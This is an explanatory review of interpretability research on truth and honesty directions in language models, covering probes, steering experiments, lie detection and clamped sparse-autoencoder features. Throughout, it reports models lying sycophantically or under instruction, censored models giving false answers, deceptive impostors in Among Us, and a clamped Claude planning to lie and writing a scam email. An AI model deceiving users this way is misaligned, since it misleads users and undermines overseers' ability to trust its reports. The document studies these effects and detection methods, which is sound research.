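A small example shows why this works. Suppose that one coordinate of the activation rises when a statement is true, and another rises when the things it mentions belong together. Paris and France belong together whether or not the statement contains "not", so the second coordinate is higher for true affirmative statements and for false negated ones. Suppose the step from false to true is t_A = (1, 1.5) in affirmative statements and t_N = (1, −1.5) in negated ones. A probe along t_A scores the negated step as 1 × 1 + 1.5 × (−1.5) = −1.25, so it ranks false negated statements above true ones. A probe along the sum of the two vectors, (2, 0), responds only to truth.

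Vicidomini found this pattern in a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The score was AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance. The affirmative direction scored 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, which means it reliably ranked false negated statements above true ones. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

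This answers the objection about negation, but not the one about properties that coincide with truth. It also matters for steering. In the example, a false negated statement must shift by (1, −1.5) to look like a true one, but steering along the affirmative direction would shift it by (1, 1.5). That would raise the truth coordinate but move the other coordinate the wrong way.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

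Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested truth probes on a much wider range of material. They compiled true and false statements of five kinds:

- Definitional: "A triangle has three sides."
- Empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level."
- Logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C."
- Fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor."
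- Ethical: a judgement on whether a described action is wrong.

They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a multiple-choice science question without any context, then asked it again after a supposed expert, such as a physics professor, had endorsed an answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. Llama 3.3 70B, their main model, switched 8.5% of the time. In the matching honest cases, the expert endorsed the answer the model had already given, so the model agrees with the user in both the lies and the honest cases.

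The other set, expectation-inverted lying, pairs true and false statements with an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues counted the true statements as lies.

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on both sets of lies, barely better than chance. The activations did contain the information, since a probe trained on either set of lies scored above 0.95 on new examples from that set. A single probe trained on all the material also did well on every set. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists, and that training on one kind of truth fails to find it.

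Because the labels in the expectation-inverted set are reversed, a probe that still tracked literal truth would score close to 0 on it. A probe that tracked whether the speaker was meeting expectations would score close to 1. The actual score was 0.55, so the instruction to pretend must change how the model represents the statements. The probe trained on this set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, as one would expect if it had partly learned to treat true statements as lies.

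A model that gives a sycophantic answer may not be lying. A physics professor's opinion is evidence about a physics question, so an unsure model could reasonably switch to the professor's answer. The model did switch more often when it was less confident in its first answer. If it came to represent the professor's answer as true, an ordinary truth probe should not flag that answer.

Training a model as a chat assistant appears to affect this result. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

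To separate general directions from specific ones, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on examples from all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and kept training new probes and removing their directions in the same way. The first direction classified between 85% and 100% of the examples correctly, depending on the domain. After removing several shared directions, they repeated the procedure within each domain and found directions that work well in that domain but perform close to chance in others. There are therefore general truth directions, domain-specific ones, and ones that work for some domains but not all.

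Comparing the directions by ordinary cosine similarity would have hidden much of this. Most pairs had a cosine near zero, including the definitional and empirical probes, even though the definitional probe scored 0.99 on empirical statements. Ying and colleagues instead used

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

where a and b are the probe directions and Σ is the covariance of the test activations, which records how they vary together. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. It accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. That is less surprising than it sounds, because one of the two probes was trained for the test domain, and a probe whose readings closely follow those of a good classifier will classify well too. The practical lesson is that two trained probes can have a low cosine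 and still read nearly the same thing.

These results cast doubt on using truth probes to catch lies. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believe. The detectors that read activations did much worse on these models than on models merely prompted to lie, and Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably mislead without saying anything false, so detecting falsehood is also not the same as detecting deception.

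### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues next tested whether the directions affect a model's answers. They used Llama 8B and 1,024 factual questions from one benchmark, SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured

diff = log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

before and after steering. The 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

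These are very small effects. A difference in log-probabilities is the logarithm of the odds between the two answers, so a shift of 0.05 multiplies the odds by e^0.05, or about 1.05:

| | Domain-specific directions | General direction |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | +0.05 | −0.07 |
| Odds multiplied by | 1.051 | 0.932 |
| A 50% preference for the correct answer becomes | 51.2% | 48.3% |
| A 90% preference for the correct answer becomes | 90.4% | 89.4% |

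Overturning a 90% preference for a wrong answer would take a shift of about 2.2, which is 44 times the average effect of the specific directions. Even on the tenth of questions where the model was most confident, the shifts were about +0.10 and −0.11. Steering had almost no effect where the model initially favoured the wrong answer. Ying and colleagues call the effects modest and say that steering adjusts the model's confidence but doesn't reliably change its answers.

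The interpretation also depends on the sign of the edit. Steering added αd to the output of the MLP step at layer 15, with α = −2, so it subtracted the direction d. If d points from false to true, as in Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the edit pushed the model towards falsehood, and the improvement would be evidence against the usual interpretation. Ying and colleagues do not specify which way d points, but they call lying replies positive and honest ones negative when describing the sycophancy data. If the same convention applies here, d points towards lying and subtracting it pushes towards truth, which is how they interpret the result. Repeating the edit with α = +2 would help test whether d represents truth, because if it does, the effect should be roughly reversed.

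The choice of questions favours the specific directions, because SimpleQA tests factual knowledge and most of those directions come from factual statements. The general direction also has to separate sycophantic answers from honest ones, which doesn't help with these questions, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The ranking could be different on questions where a user presses for a wrong answer. The experiment also compares truth directions only with one another. Because the shifts are so small, a random direction of the same length would be a useful comparison.

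### Why a readable direction may not drive answers

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the model's answers. Suppose a model stores truth about geography in one coordinate, truth about medicine in another, and so on for 16 domains, and that its later layers use only the geography coordinate to answer geography questions. A probe with equal weights on all 16 coordinates can detect truth in every domain, because only one coordinate varies at a time. But an edit of length 1 along this probe raises each of the 16 coordinates by only 0.25, so the probe would make a weak steering vector.

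This explains why the general direction would have a weak effect, but not why it would make answers worse. For that, some other part of the edit must also affect the output. The experiment's results hint at this, since the general direction made both answers more probable and increased the wrong answer's probability more. The specific directions that helped mainly made the wrong answer less probable.

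The method used to find the directions could also be responsible. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups and may tilt the direction to avoid interference from other features. In Marks and Tegmark's 13-billion-parameter model, logistic regression on city statements gave an NIE of only 0.13 for false statements, compared with 0.77 for the difference in means. A general direction computed by difference in means might therefore steer better than the one Ying and colleagues tested.

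Judging a statement and answering a question are different tasks. A state that means "the statement just read is true" is useful when the model has to label that statement. While the model is reading a question, there is no statement for the state to describe, and later layers may not use it. So even if the general direction represents truth accurately, steering along it may not improve answers.

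### A test with control words

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, steered 16 open models partway through a statement, just before the word that makes it true or false, as in "The city of Riga is in". They shifted the last activation forwards and, separately, backwards along a truth direction. They measured how each shift changed the log-probability of the correct ending and of a random sequence of tokens of the same length. The random ending is a control for specificity, because an edit that disturbs the whole output should affect both endings.

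The quantity of interest is a difference between two differences:

β₃ = (correct ending: forwards − backwards) − (random ending: forwards − backwards)

Suppose the forward edit raises the correct ending by 0.6 and the random one by 0.4, and the backward edit lowers them by 0.5 and 0.3. Then β₃ = 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4. Of the total effect of 1.1 on the correct ending, 0.7 was a general disturbance that also affected the random ending, and 0.4 was specific to the correct one.

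Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad divided β₃ by the spread of the results that their statistical model left unexplained, and took the absolute value. They call this the normalized interaction effect and also abbreviate it NIE, but it isn't comparable with Marks and Tegmark's measure. With three datasets and 16 models, there were 48 combinations:

| Direction | Normalized interaction effect | Combinations with a significant effect |
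|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.155 | 24 of 48 |
| Support vector machine, a standard classifier | 0.334 | 34 of 48 |
| Bürger and colleagues' method | 0.411 | 40 of 48 |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's method | 0.439 | 41 of 48 |

Their own method trains on every token of a statement and separates true statements from false ones and from those that are neither true nor false. The difference in means had steered best in Marks and Tegmark's experiment but came last here. This may be because it is computed from the ends of finished statements, while this edit acts on an unfinished one.

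These results show that several truth directions affect specific endings in many models, but not that they always make correct endings more likely. The measure takes an absolute value, so a direction that makes correct endings less likely counts just as much. Random endings are also a weak comparison, because an edit that favoured country names in general would raise "Latvia" relative to random tokens, but not relative to "Estonia". Ying and colleagues' comparison with wrong answers is stricter, and the effects they found were tiny.

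The third group of statements consists of sentences about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which a model can't have learned anything about. Difference-in-means probes often confidently classified these as true or false, which is another problem with using a single truth axis. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also trained separate directions for "true" and "false", and these were not exactly opposite, so subtracting the "true" direction from an activation doesn't necessarily have the same effect as adding the "false" one.

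### How training could produce a truth direction

Language models learn to predict text, much of which is false, so it isn't obvious why they should represent truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a writer who calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

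False statements in news articles show a modest tendency to occur together. In a collection that labels whether each reported event happened, about 2.1% of event mentions were definitely false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if false mentions were spread at random.

To study the consequences, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of two subjects and two attributes, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random. Knowing which case applies improves the prediction of the second attribute by up to

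H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is a full bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, the models learned to separate true sequences from false ones along a line. They memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches of training data, and the truth direction appeared much later, at around 7,500.

The simplest model has one layer. Attention combines the vectors for the first subject and its attribute. Training makes these vectors nearly cancel when the attribute is the one the model has memorised, while a wrong attribute leaves a large remainder. The model then rescales the whole activation to a fixed length. Suppose its memory of the second subject's attribute contributes a signal of 1, at right angles to a remainder of 0.5 after a true statement or 2 after a false one. Rescaling to length 1 leaves a memory signal of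 0.89 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. The model therefore relies more on its memory after a true statement than after a false one.

On this account, the model uses a truth direction to set how much it relies on what it has memorised. The direction represents the reliability of the surrounding text as much as the truth of any one statement. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in Llama 3 8B, using statements about which languages people speak. Two false sentences before the test sentence made the correct answer 4.55 times less probable than two true ones did. Adding three times the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after the false sentences.

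This may help explain why steering had so little effect in Ying and colleagues' experiment. After a run of false sentences, the model relies less on its own memory, and the vector can restore that reliance. A plain question doesn't reduce it, so the vector has less to correct. This explanation is tentative because the studies used different directions and tasks, and Ravfogel and colleagues say that their toy mechanism is unlikely to be exactly what large models use.

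### Truth or agreement with the training text

Truth directions do not only track how probable a sentence is, since good truth probes correctly classify negated statements, in which the false version is often the more probable one. The directions may still track agreement with what the training text says about a subject, which is harder to rule out. A model could represent "Paris is not in France" as conflicting with its training text even though the sentence is a likely sequence of words.

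In Ravfogel and colleagues' theory, truth is only agreement, because they define the "true" attribute as the one that most often appears with the subject. If most of the training text gave the wrong capital for a country, a model could form the same kind of direction with the wrong capital on the "true" side.

Training might still favour truth if errors are harder to learn. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave it 59.0%, while smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule,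 the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, and much of the shortfall was because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. One false rule of a different design did receive less probability than the correct solution, for unclear reasons. Krestnikov measured only the models' outputs, but the results suggest that training does little to separate a truth from an equally systematic falsehood.

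Probes trained on Ying and colleagues' fictional statements also work on statements about chemistry and geography, even though a statement like "Peter Pan can fly" is true in the story and false of the world. The model may be treating the sentence as short for "in the story, Peter Pan can fly", which is literally true. It is at least as natural to say that the direction groups statements that fit what the model has read about their subject. Such a direction could still help catch a model that misstates a capital city, but it would not flag a falsehood that the training text repeats consistently.

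## Honesty and deception directions

A statement can be true without being honest. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model gives Sydney a probability of 80% and Canberra 20%. If it is instructed to mislead the user, it may answer "Canberra". That answer is true but dishonest, because the model has little confidence in it. Without the instructions it would have said "Sydney", which is false but honest. "Sydney, without any doubt" would be less honest, because it overstates the model's confidence.

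*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) also distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids asserting false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it thinks is true. A model can say something false because it is mistaken or because it is lying, and an accuracy test doesn't separate the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy by pressuring models to lie. Larger models were more accurate on it, but no more honest. Probes for ordinary truths also did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, so researchers who want to steer honesty need a contrast other than true versus false statements.

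### Two early methods

The first well-known attempt, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), still used true and false answers. It took 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA and paired each with its listed true and false answers, which gave 5,918 pairs. Li and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on these pairs and trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head. The best probe classified 83.3% of new pairs correctly, but the model's own answers were true only about 32% of the time. Li and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the model contains knowledge that its answers don't show. However, the probe had an easier task than the model, because it only had to sort a supplied answer into one of two groups.

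Their edit shifts the outputs of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here θ is the difference-in-means direction from false to true answers, and σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along it. The researchers set α to 15, so the edit moves each of these heads by 15 standard deviations, much further than ordinary inputs would. They compared it with other methods that also used 5% of the questions:

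| Method | True answers | True × informative | True answer ranked first among given options |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% | 24.2% |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Steering | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| Examples and steering | 53.5% | 51.4% | 32.5% |

Steering made the model's written answers more truthful, but hardly changed how often it ranked a true answer above the false ones. Part of the gain came from the model replying "I have no comment" more often as α increased. That reply counts as true, so the second column multiplies the truth score by a score for informativeness. Caution can't be the whole explanation, because the same edit raised accuracy from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where a non-answer gets no credit. In a separate comparison, random directions had almost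 no effect.

The model only read answers that other people had written, so this contrast does not concern honesty. True answers to such questions also tend to correct a myth, so the direction may partly reflect a sober or sceptical tone.

Zou and colleagues tried to isolate honesty by telling a model to be honest or dishonest and having it process the same true statement either way. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its own version of this dataset. One instruction tells the model that its role is to provide accurate information and the other that its role is to provide false information, but both are followed by the reply that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. Zou and colleagues subtracted the activations in each pair and took the direction along which these differences varied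 most. In more than 90% of new examples, this direction correctly identified which instruction the model had received. When they added the direction to a model that had been lying about the location of the world's highest mountain, it named Mount Everest, and when they subtracted it from an honest model, that model lied.

For TruthfulQA, Zou and colleagues built steering vectors from instructions to answer truthfully or untruthfully. Adding a fixed vector raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 31.0% to 34.1%, and of the 13-billion-parameter model from 35.9% to 42.4%. A second method runs each new question under both instructions and adds the difference in activations, so the vector changes with the question. It raised accuracy to 47.9% and 54.0%. This method is closer to amplifying a prompt than to steering along a general honesty direction, although Zou and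 colleagues found that asking the models to be truthful did not help on its own.

The statement is the same in both conditions, so the direction can't just track whether the text is true. But this also means that the "dishonest" condition contains no lie. The two conditions differ in the instruction, the role it assigns, and perhaps the tone of the continuation the model predicts. When Zou and colleagues used the direction as a lie detector, it also responded to the words "say that I did better" in a reply where the model explained why it would not lie, so it seems to respond to deception as a topic as well as to the act of deceiving.

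Role instructions can have odd effects. In an example from *AntiPaSTO* (2026), a model must decide whether to tell its boss a white lie about being late after a party. Its score for lying was 1.125 without a role. Telling it to pretend to be honest lowered the score to 0.125, but telling it to pretend to be dishonest also lowered it, to 0.375. Yet most earlier work on honesty steering built its contrasts from instructions, as Glover notes in *Caught and Corrected*.

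### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

In most 2025 comparisons, steering did worse than other methods. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* reviews a study in which Anthropic researchers tested honesty methods on 32 deliberately dishonest models. The summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models* reports that fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65%. Steering reportedly cut dishonesty by only about 15%.

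Other attempts had mixed results. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) spread the edit over many layers and improved honesty on MASK in six of seven models. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) identified a "dishonesty" direction, but steering along it had negligible or inconsistent effects in a first pilot.

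The strongest steering results come from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model writes its own reply to each prompt, and a logistic regression on the average activations gives the direction and a boundary between the honest and dishonest groups.

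Their edits change a token's activation only if it lies on the dishonest side of the boundary. One sets the component along the direction to a value typical of honest replies. The other reflects the activation across the boundary, so that tokens close to it barely move. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering*, the team's online summary, gives these results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Measure | No steering | Set to honest value | Reflect |
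|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty on MASK | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Honesty on MASK after fine-tuning on risky financial data | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| Crewmates' win rate in the game Among Us | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Replies to everyday requests preferred to the unsteered model's (50% is parity) | – | about 9% | about 42% |

In Among Us, impostors must deceive the crewmates to win, and the researchers steered only the impostors. Impostors also lose if they play badly, and the first edit could well have caused this because it damaged everyday replies so much. The reflecting edit did much less damage and still raised the crewmates' win rate to 80%, so poor play is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

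Herbster and colleagues blame the weak results of earlier steering studies on poor contrast data and the wrong choice of layer. This is plausible, since their effect peaked sharply around layer 26 of 80. Their gains from steering are similar in size to earlier gains from fine-tuning, but the two results come from separate studies, so they aren't a direct comparison of the methods.

Casademunt and colleagues compared steering with other ways of getting honest answers from two Qwen3 models, whose training makes them censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse or give false answers, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must have the relevant knowledge. On 90 questions, the most reliable methods were putting examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on unrelated honesty data, and having the model continue plain text without the usual chat format. Steering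 was less reliable, and no method removed all the false answers. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the known facts before honesty fine-tuning and 73% after it.

However, a method may make a model's answers more honest without acting on its concept of honesty. Filling the prompt with random chat exchanges also made the Qwen models more truthful, as did fine-tuning on the ordinary instructions in Alpaca. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some methods succeed by impairing the model's ability to hide information. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* similarly reports that training models on true final answers and training them on false ones had the same effect on their behaviour on these censorship questions. A steering study that reports only a rise in honesty can't rule out such an explanation.

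A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue, as Smith and Chughtai (2025) point out. Cooney surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found, for most of them, only limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The censored Qwen models are a better example of lying, because when Casademunt and colleagues showed them their own answers as if another model had written them, they picked out the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

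### Deception features and claims of experience

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, used steering to test whether a model's statements about itself are sincere. They first prompted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to focus on their own focusing, stay with the present state and avoid third-person explanation. The models then often described a subjective experience, but they denied having one under most control prompts.

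The researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B using sparse autoencoder features with labels about deception or role-play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". After the self-focus prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly. They ran 50 trials with features suppressed and 50 with features amplified, steering two to four features together in each trial. The model said it was conscious in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and 16% with them amplified.

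The inference to sincere self-report has three steps:

1. The features promote deception or role-play, so suppressing them makes the model more sincere.
2. With the features suppressed, the model claims experience more often.
3. The claims are therefore more likely to be sincere than the denials.

Berg and colleagues conclude that their results, taken at face value, mean the models may be role-playing when they deny experience. They do not claim that the models are conscious. Even a sincere claim of experience would not show this, because a sincere speaker can be wrong, like the model that sincerely names Sydney.

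Berg and colleagues checked the first step with TruthfulQA. The model answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified, and suppression gave more truthful answers in 28 of 29 question categories. The features therefore affect more than talk about consciousness. But the paper gives no score for the unsteered model, so suppression may have improved the answers, or amplification may only have made them worse. Accuracy is also an indirect sign of honesty. Many false answers on TruthfulQA are myths or stories, and suppressing a feature for fiction and pretence could make these less likely without changing whether the model says what it believes.

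One rival explanation is that the edit changes how readily the model says yes. The question always made "yes" the claim of experience, so a push towards assent would look the same as sincerity. Against this, Berg and colleagues found no claims of experience under either edit after three control prompts, including one about Roman history. That rules out a push strong enough to produce "yes" everywhere, but not a moderate one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suppression adds 2.4 to the log-odds of "yes" and amplification subtracts 2.4:

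| Prompt | Log-odds without steering | "Yes" with suppression | "Yes" with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on focusing | 0.8 | 96% | 17% |
| Control | −8 | 0.4% | Almost 0% |

This reproduces the main result, and the 20 trials that Berg and colleagues ran for each control would usually contain no "yes" at all.

Role-play is harder to assess because a model could either claim or deny experience as part of a role. Berg and colleagues argue that if the claims of experience were a performance, amplifying role-play features should have produced more of them. One of these features is labeled as keeping up a role by concealing an artificial nature, and amplifying it led to denials. This is good evidence against the simplest role-play explanation. It is also a reason to doubt that the labels describe what the edits do, since a model that conceals its artificial nature should not announce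 that it is a machine.

Judging by the replies, another possibility is that the features introduce the idea of pretence. With the features amplified, one reply ended "I am denying awareness because I was trained to do so." Others described the model's own words as an illusion or a fabrication. A model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to say this. With the features suppressed, typical replies were "Yes. I am here. Now." These continue the style the self-focus prompt asked for, as one might expect if the edit removed the idea that the exchange was a performance. Both patterns could occur without a change in what the model believes about itself.

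Berg and colleagues also considered whether suppressing the features undoes the training that makes chat models deny being conscious. They tested the same edits on prompts for violent, sexual and other material that such training discourages. Ratings for harmful content stayed close to the minimum when the features were suppressed, so the edit does not cancel safety training in general. Berg and colleagues accept that they can't rule out that it partly weakens the trained denial of consciousness.

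### A changed-task test for honesty

Researchers could test the interpretation of Berg and colleagues' result by also asking the question in reverse. If suppression makes the model report a belief that it is conscious, it should answer "yes" when asked whether it has experiences and "no" when asked whether it lacks them. If suppression instead makes the model more likely to agree, it should answer "yes" both times. Researchers could also ask, after the same self-focus prompt, about things that are plainly false of the model, such as whether it had breakfast. A more sincere model should still say no. Neither test would settle whether the model has experiences.

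For honesty in general, the test needs situations in which the honest reply takes different forms. Two likely impostors for an honesty direction are a tendency to confess and a tendency to be cautious:

| Situation | Honest reply | Push towards confessing | Push towards caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model made the mistake that the user asks about | Admits it | Admits it | Hedges |
| The model did not make the mistake | Denies it | Admits it | Hedges |
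| The model knows an unwelcome fact | States it | Little change | Hedges |
| The model does not know the answer | Says so | Little change | Says so |

Herbster and colleagues took their direction from the first situation. In all of their training scenarios the model had failed at something, so the honest reply was always an admission. In Among Us, too, they steered only players with something to hide. Steering the crewmates would be the natural next step. An innocent player who is accused should keep denying the accusation if the edit makes the model more honest, but should confess falsely if the edit instead pushes it towards confessing.

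The direction may be narrower than honesty. Activations from ordinary replies to everyday requests lay near the boundary or on its dishonest side, which is how Herbster and colleagues explain the damage their first edit did to such replies. An honest answer to a request for a recipe contains no admission, so a direction that tracks admissions would not place it clearly on the honest side. The gains on MASK are evidence against a direction that tracks only admissions, because MASK requires the model to state facts it knows despite instructions to lie about them. That is closer to the third situation, and a push towards confessing would not obviously help. Together, these results make it unlikely that the direction represents only confession, but it could still represent a general tendency to disclose.

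The third situation also arises in the censored Qwen models, without any instruction to lie. Casademunt and colleagues took their steering vector from statements such as the one about the blue whale and applied it to questions about censored history, so the honest answer was both unwelcome and quite unlike the training examples. Linear probes trained on the same kind of data detected false answers to these questions, though they did worse than asking the model to check its answer in the larger model and about as well in the smaller one. Steering was not one of the more reliable ways to change the answers, so the results are better evidence for a shared internal signal than for a direction that controls honesty.

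The effect of steering on uncertain answers has been tested least. TruthfulQA gives "I have no comment" full marks for truth whether or not the model knows the answer, so it can't distinguish honestly admitting ignorance from evasion. A better test would first estimate the model's confidence on each question without steering, for instance by sampling many answers in a neutral setting. If an edit makes the model more honest, the model should then admit ignorance more often on questions where its sampled answers varied, and answer plainly where they agreed.

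## Clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Researchers build honesty vectors from a contrast they choose, such as instructions to tell the truth or to lie. A sparse autoencoder finds directions first, and people then try to work out what each one means. Berg and colleagues relied on such interpretations when they suppressed features labelled "deception" in Llama. The best-known experiments with sparse autoencoder features are those Templeton and colleagues ran on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time.

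### Finding and labelling features

With up to 34 million features, there were too many to read through, so Templeton and colleagues mostly searched by giving the model a short text about a concept and listing the features most active on a particular word. On "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features were for that bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", "Bridge" in the names of specific bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. When features for grammar or punctuation pushed those for the concept down the list, the researchers used several prompts and kept only features active on all of them and inactive on contrasting ones.

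Each feature's label is based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Claude wrote most of the short descriptions and the researchers wrote some. To check four of the labels, the researchers had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations of each feature from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clear match). Strong activations matched the labels well, and weak ones less so.

These ratings concern only what a feature responds to. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature could, in principle, respond reliably to something and have no function, so they also clamped features to see what the model would do. They had already chosen each label from texts in which the feature was active, and they clamped the feature on prompts where it was normally inactive. A label could therefore fail this test, so a success is some evidence that the label is right.

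### The Golden Gate Bridge

The published examples nearly all clamp features well outside their normal range, where 1 is the feature's highest activation on the training data:

| Label | Clamped to | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Identifies itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentions a bridge when it otherwise would not |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Flatters the user |
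| Secrecy or discreetness | 5 | Plans to lie to the user |
| Scam emails | 10 | Writes a scam email |
| Hatred and slurs | 20 | Alternates between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Internal conflicts and dilemmas | 2 | Admits that it can't forget a word |
| AI assistant | −2 | Says that it is a person |

When asked about its physical form, the model normally said it had none. With the bridge feature clamped, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", according to Anthropic's summary, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. In May 2024, Anthropic put this version online for 24 hours as "Golden Gate Claude". When asked how to spend $10, it would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'* reports that when one user asked for an apple pie recipe that didn't mention the bridge, the model gave a few steps,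 mentioned the bridge, and then wrote "Whoops, let me start over…"

The replies fitted the questions, so the edit did more than make a few words more likely. It also did more than make the model think about the bridge, since the model claimed to be the bridge, and a person can think about a bridge without doing that. The apple pie reply suggests that the model could still compare what it had written with its instructions, even though it couldn't follow them.

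Templeton and colleagues call their steering results compelling evidence that their interpretations of the features match how the model uses them. At one point, Anthropic's summary says more cautiously that understanding a model's representations doesn't tell us how the model uses them.

### Praise, secrecy and scam emails

In the sycophancy example, a user claims to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The unedited model replies that this is "a very old and well-known idiom, not a new one". With the sycophantic praise feature clamped at 5, the model accepts the claim, calls the saying brilliant, and adds "You are an unmatched genius and I am humbled in your presence!"

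The texts that activate this feature most are full of extravagant compliments, such as "Your wisdom is unquestionable". It might therefore represent flattery as a style of speech rather than sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The two would lead to different replies to a user who wants to hear criticism, such as one who says, "My saying is terrible, and I'm tired of people pretending otherwise." A sycophantic model would agree, while a push towards praise would make the model call the saying brilliant.

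With the secrecy feature clamped at 5, the model used a scratchpad, where it reasons before replying, to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. The clamp was also on while the model wrote the scratchpad, so the scratchpad isn't independent evidence of what the model was trying to do. The feature's strongest examples include talk of black ops, but also of someone who could have given money to a synagogue under a pseudonym, which is discreet without being deceptive. A model keeping a secret would avoid mentioning it to the user, while a model pushed towards secrecy as a topic would bring secrets up, but both would write about secrets in a private scratchpad.

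A third experiment started from a false claim that the model makes without clamping. When a user asks it to forget a word, it says it has, although a transformer can't forget text that is still in its context. Templeton and colleagues found that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the model's final reply. When they clamped it to 2, the model revealed the word and explained that it can't forget. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate reply.

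The edit here was milder than in most of the other examples, and it made the model's answer more truthful. But two features with quite different labels had the same effect, and there was no comparison with an unrelated feature, so it's hard to attribute the effect to what either label describes. The conflict feature was already active when the unedited model gave its false answer.

The scam email result is the hardest to reconcile with its label. The user asked only for an email asking someone to send money, which is not in itself a request for a scam. The unedited model refused anyway, writing that this "would be unethical and potentially illegal" without a legitimate reason. With the scam email feature clamped at 10, it wrote an "Urgent Request for Funds" asking the recipient to "transfer the sum of $1,000,000 to my bank account immediately".

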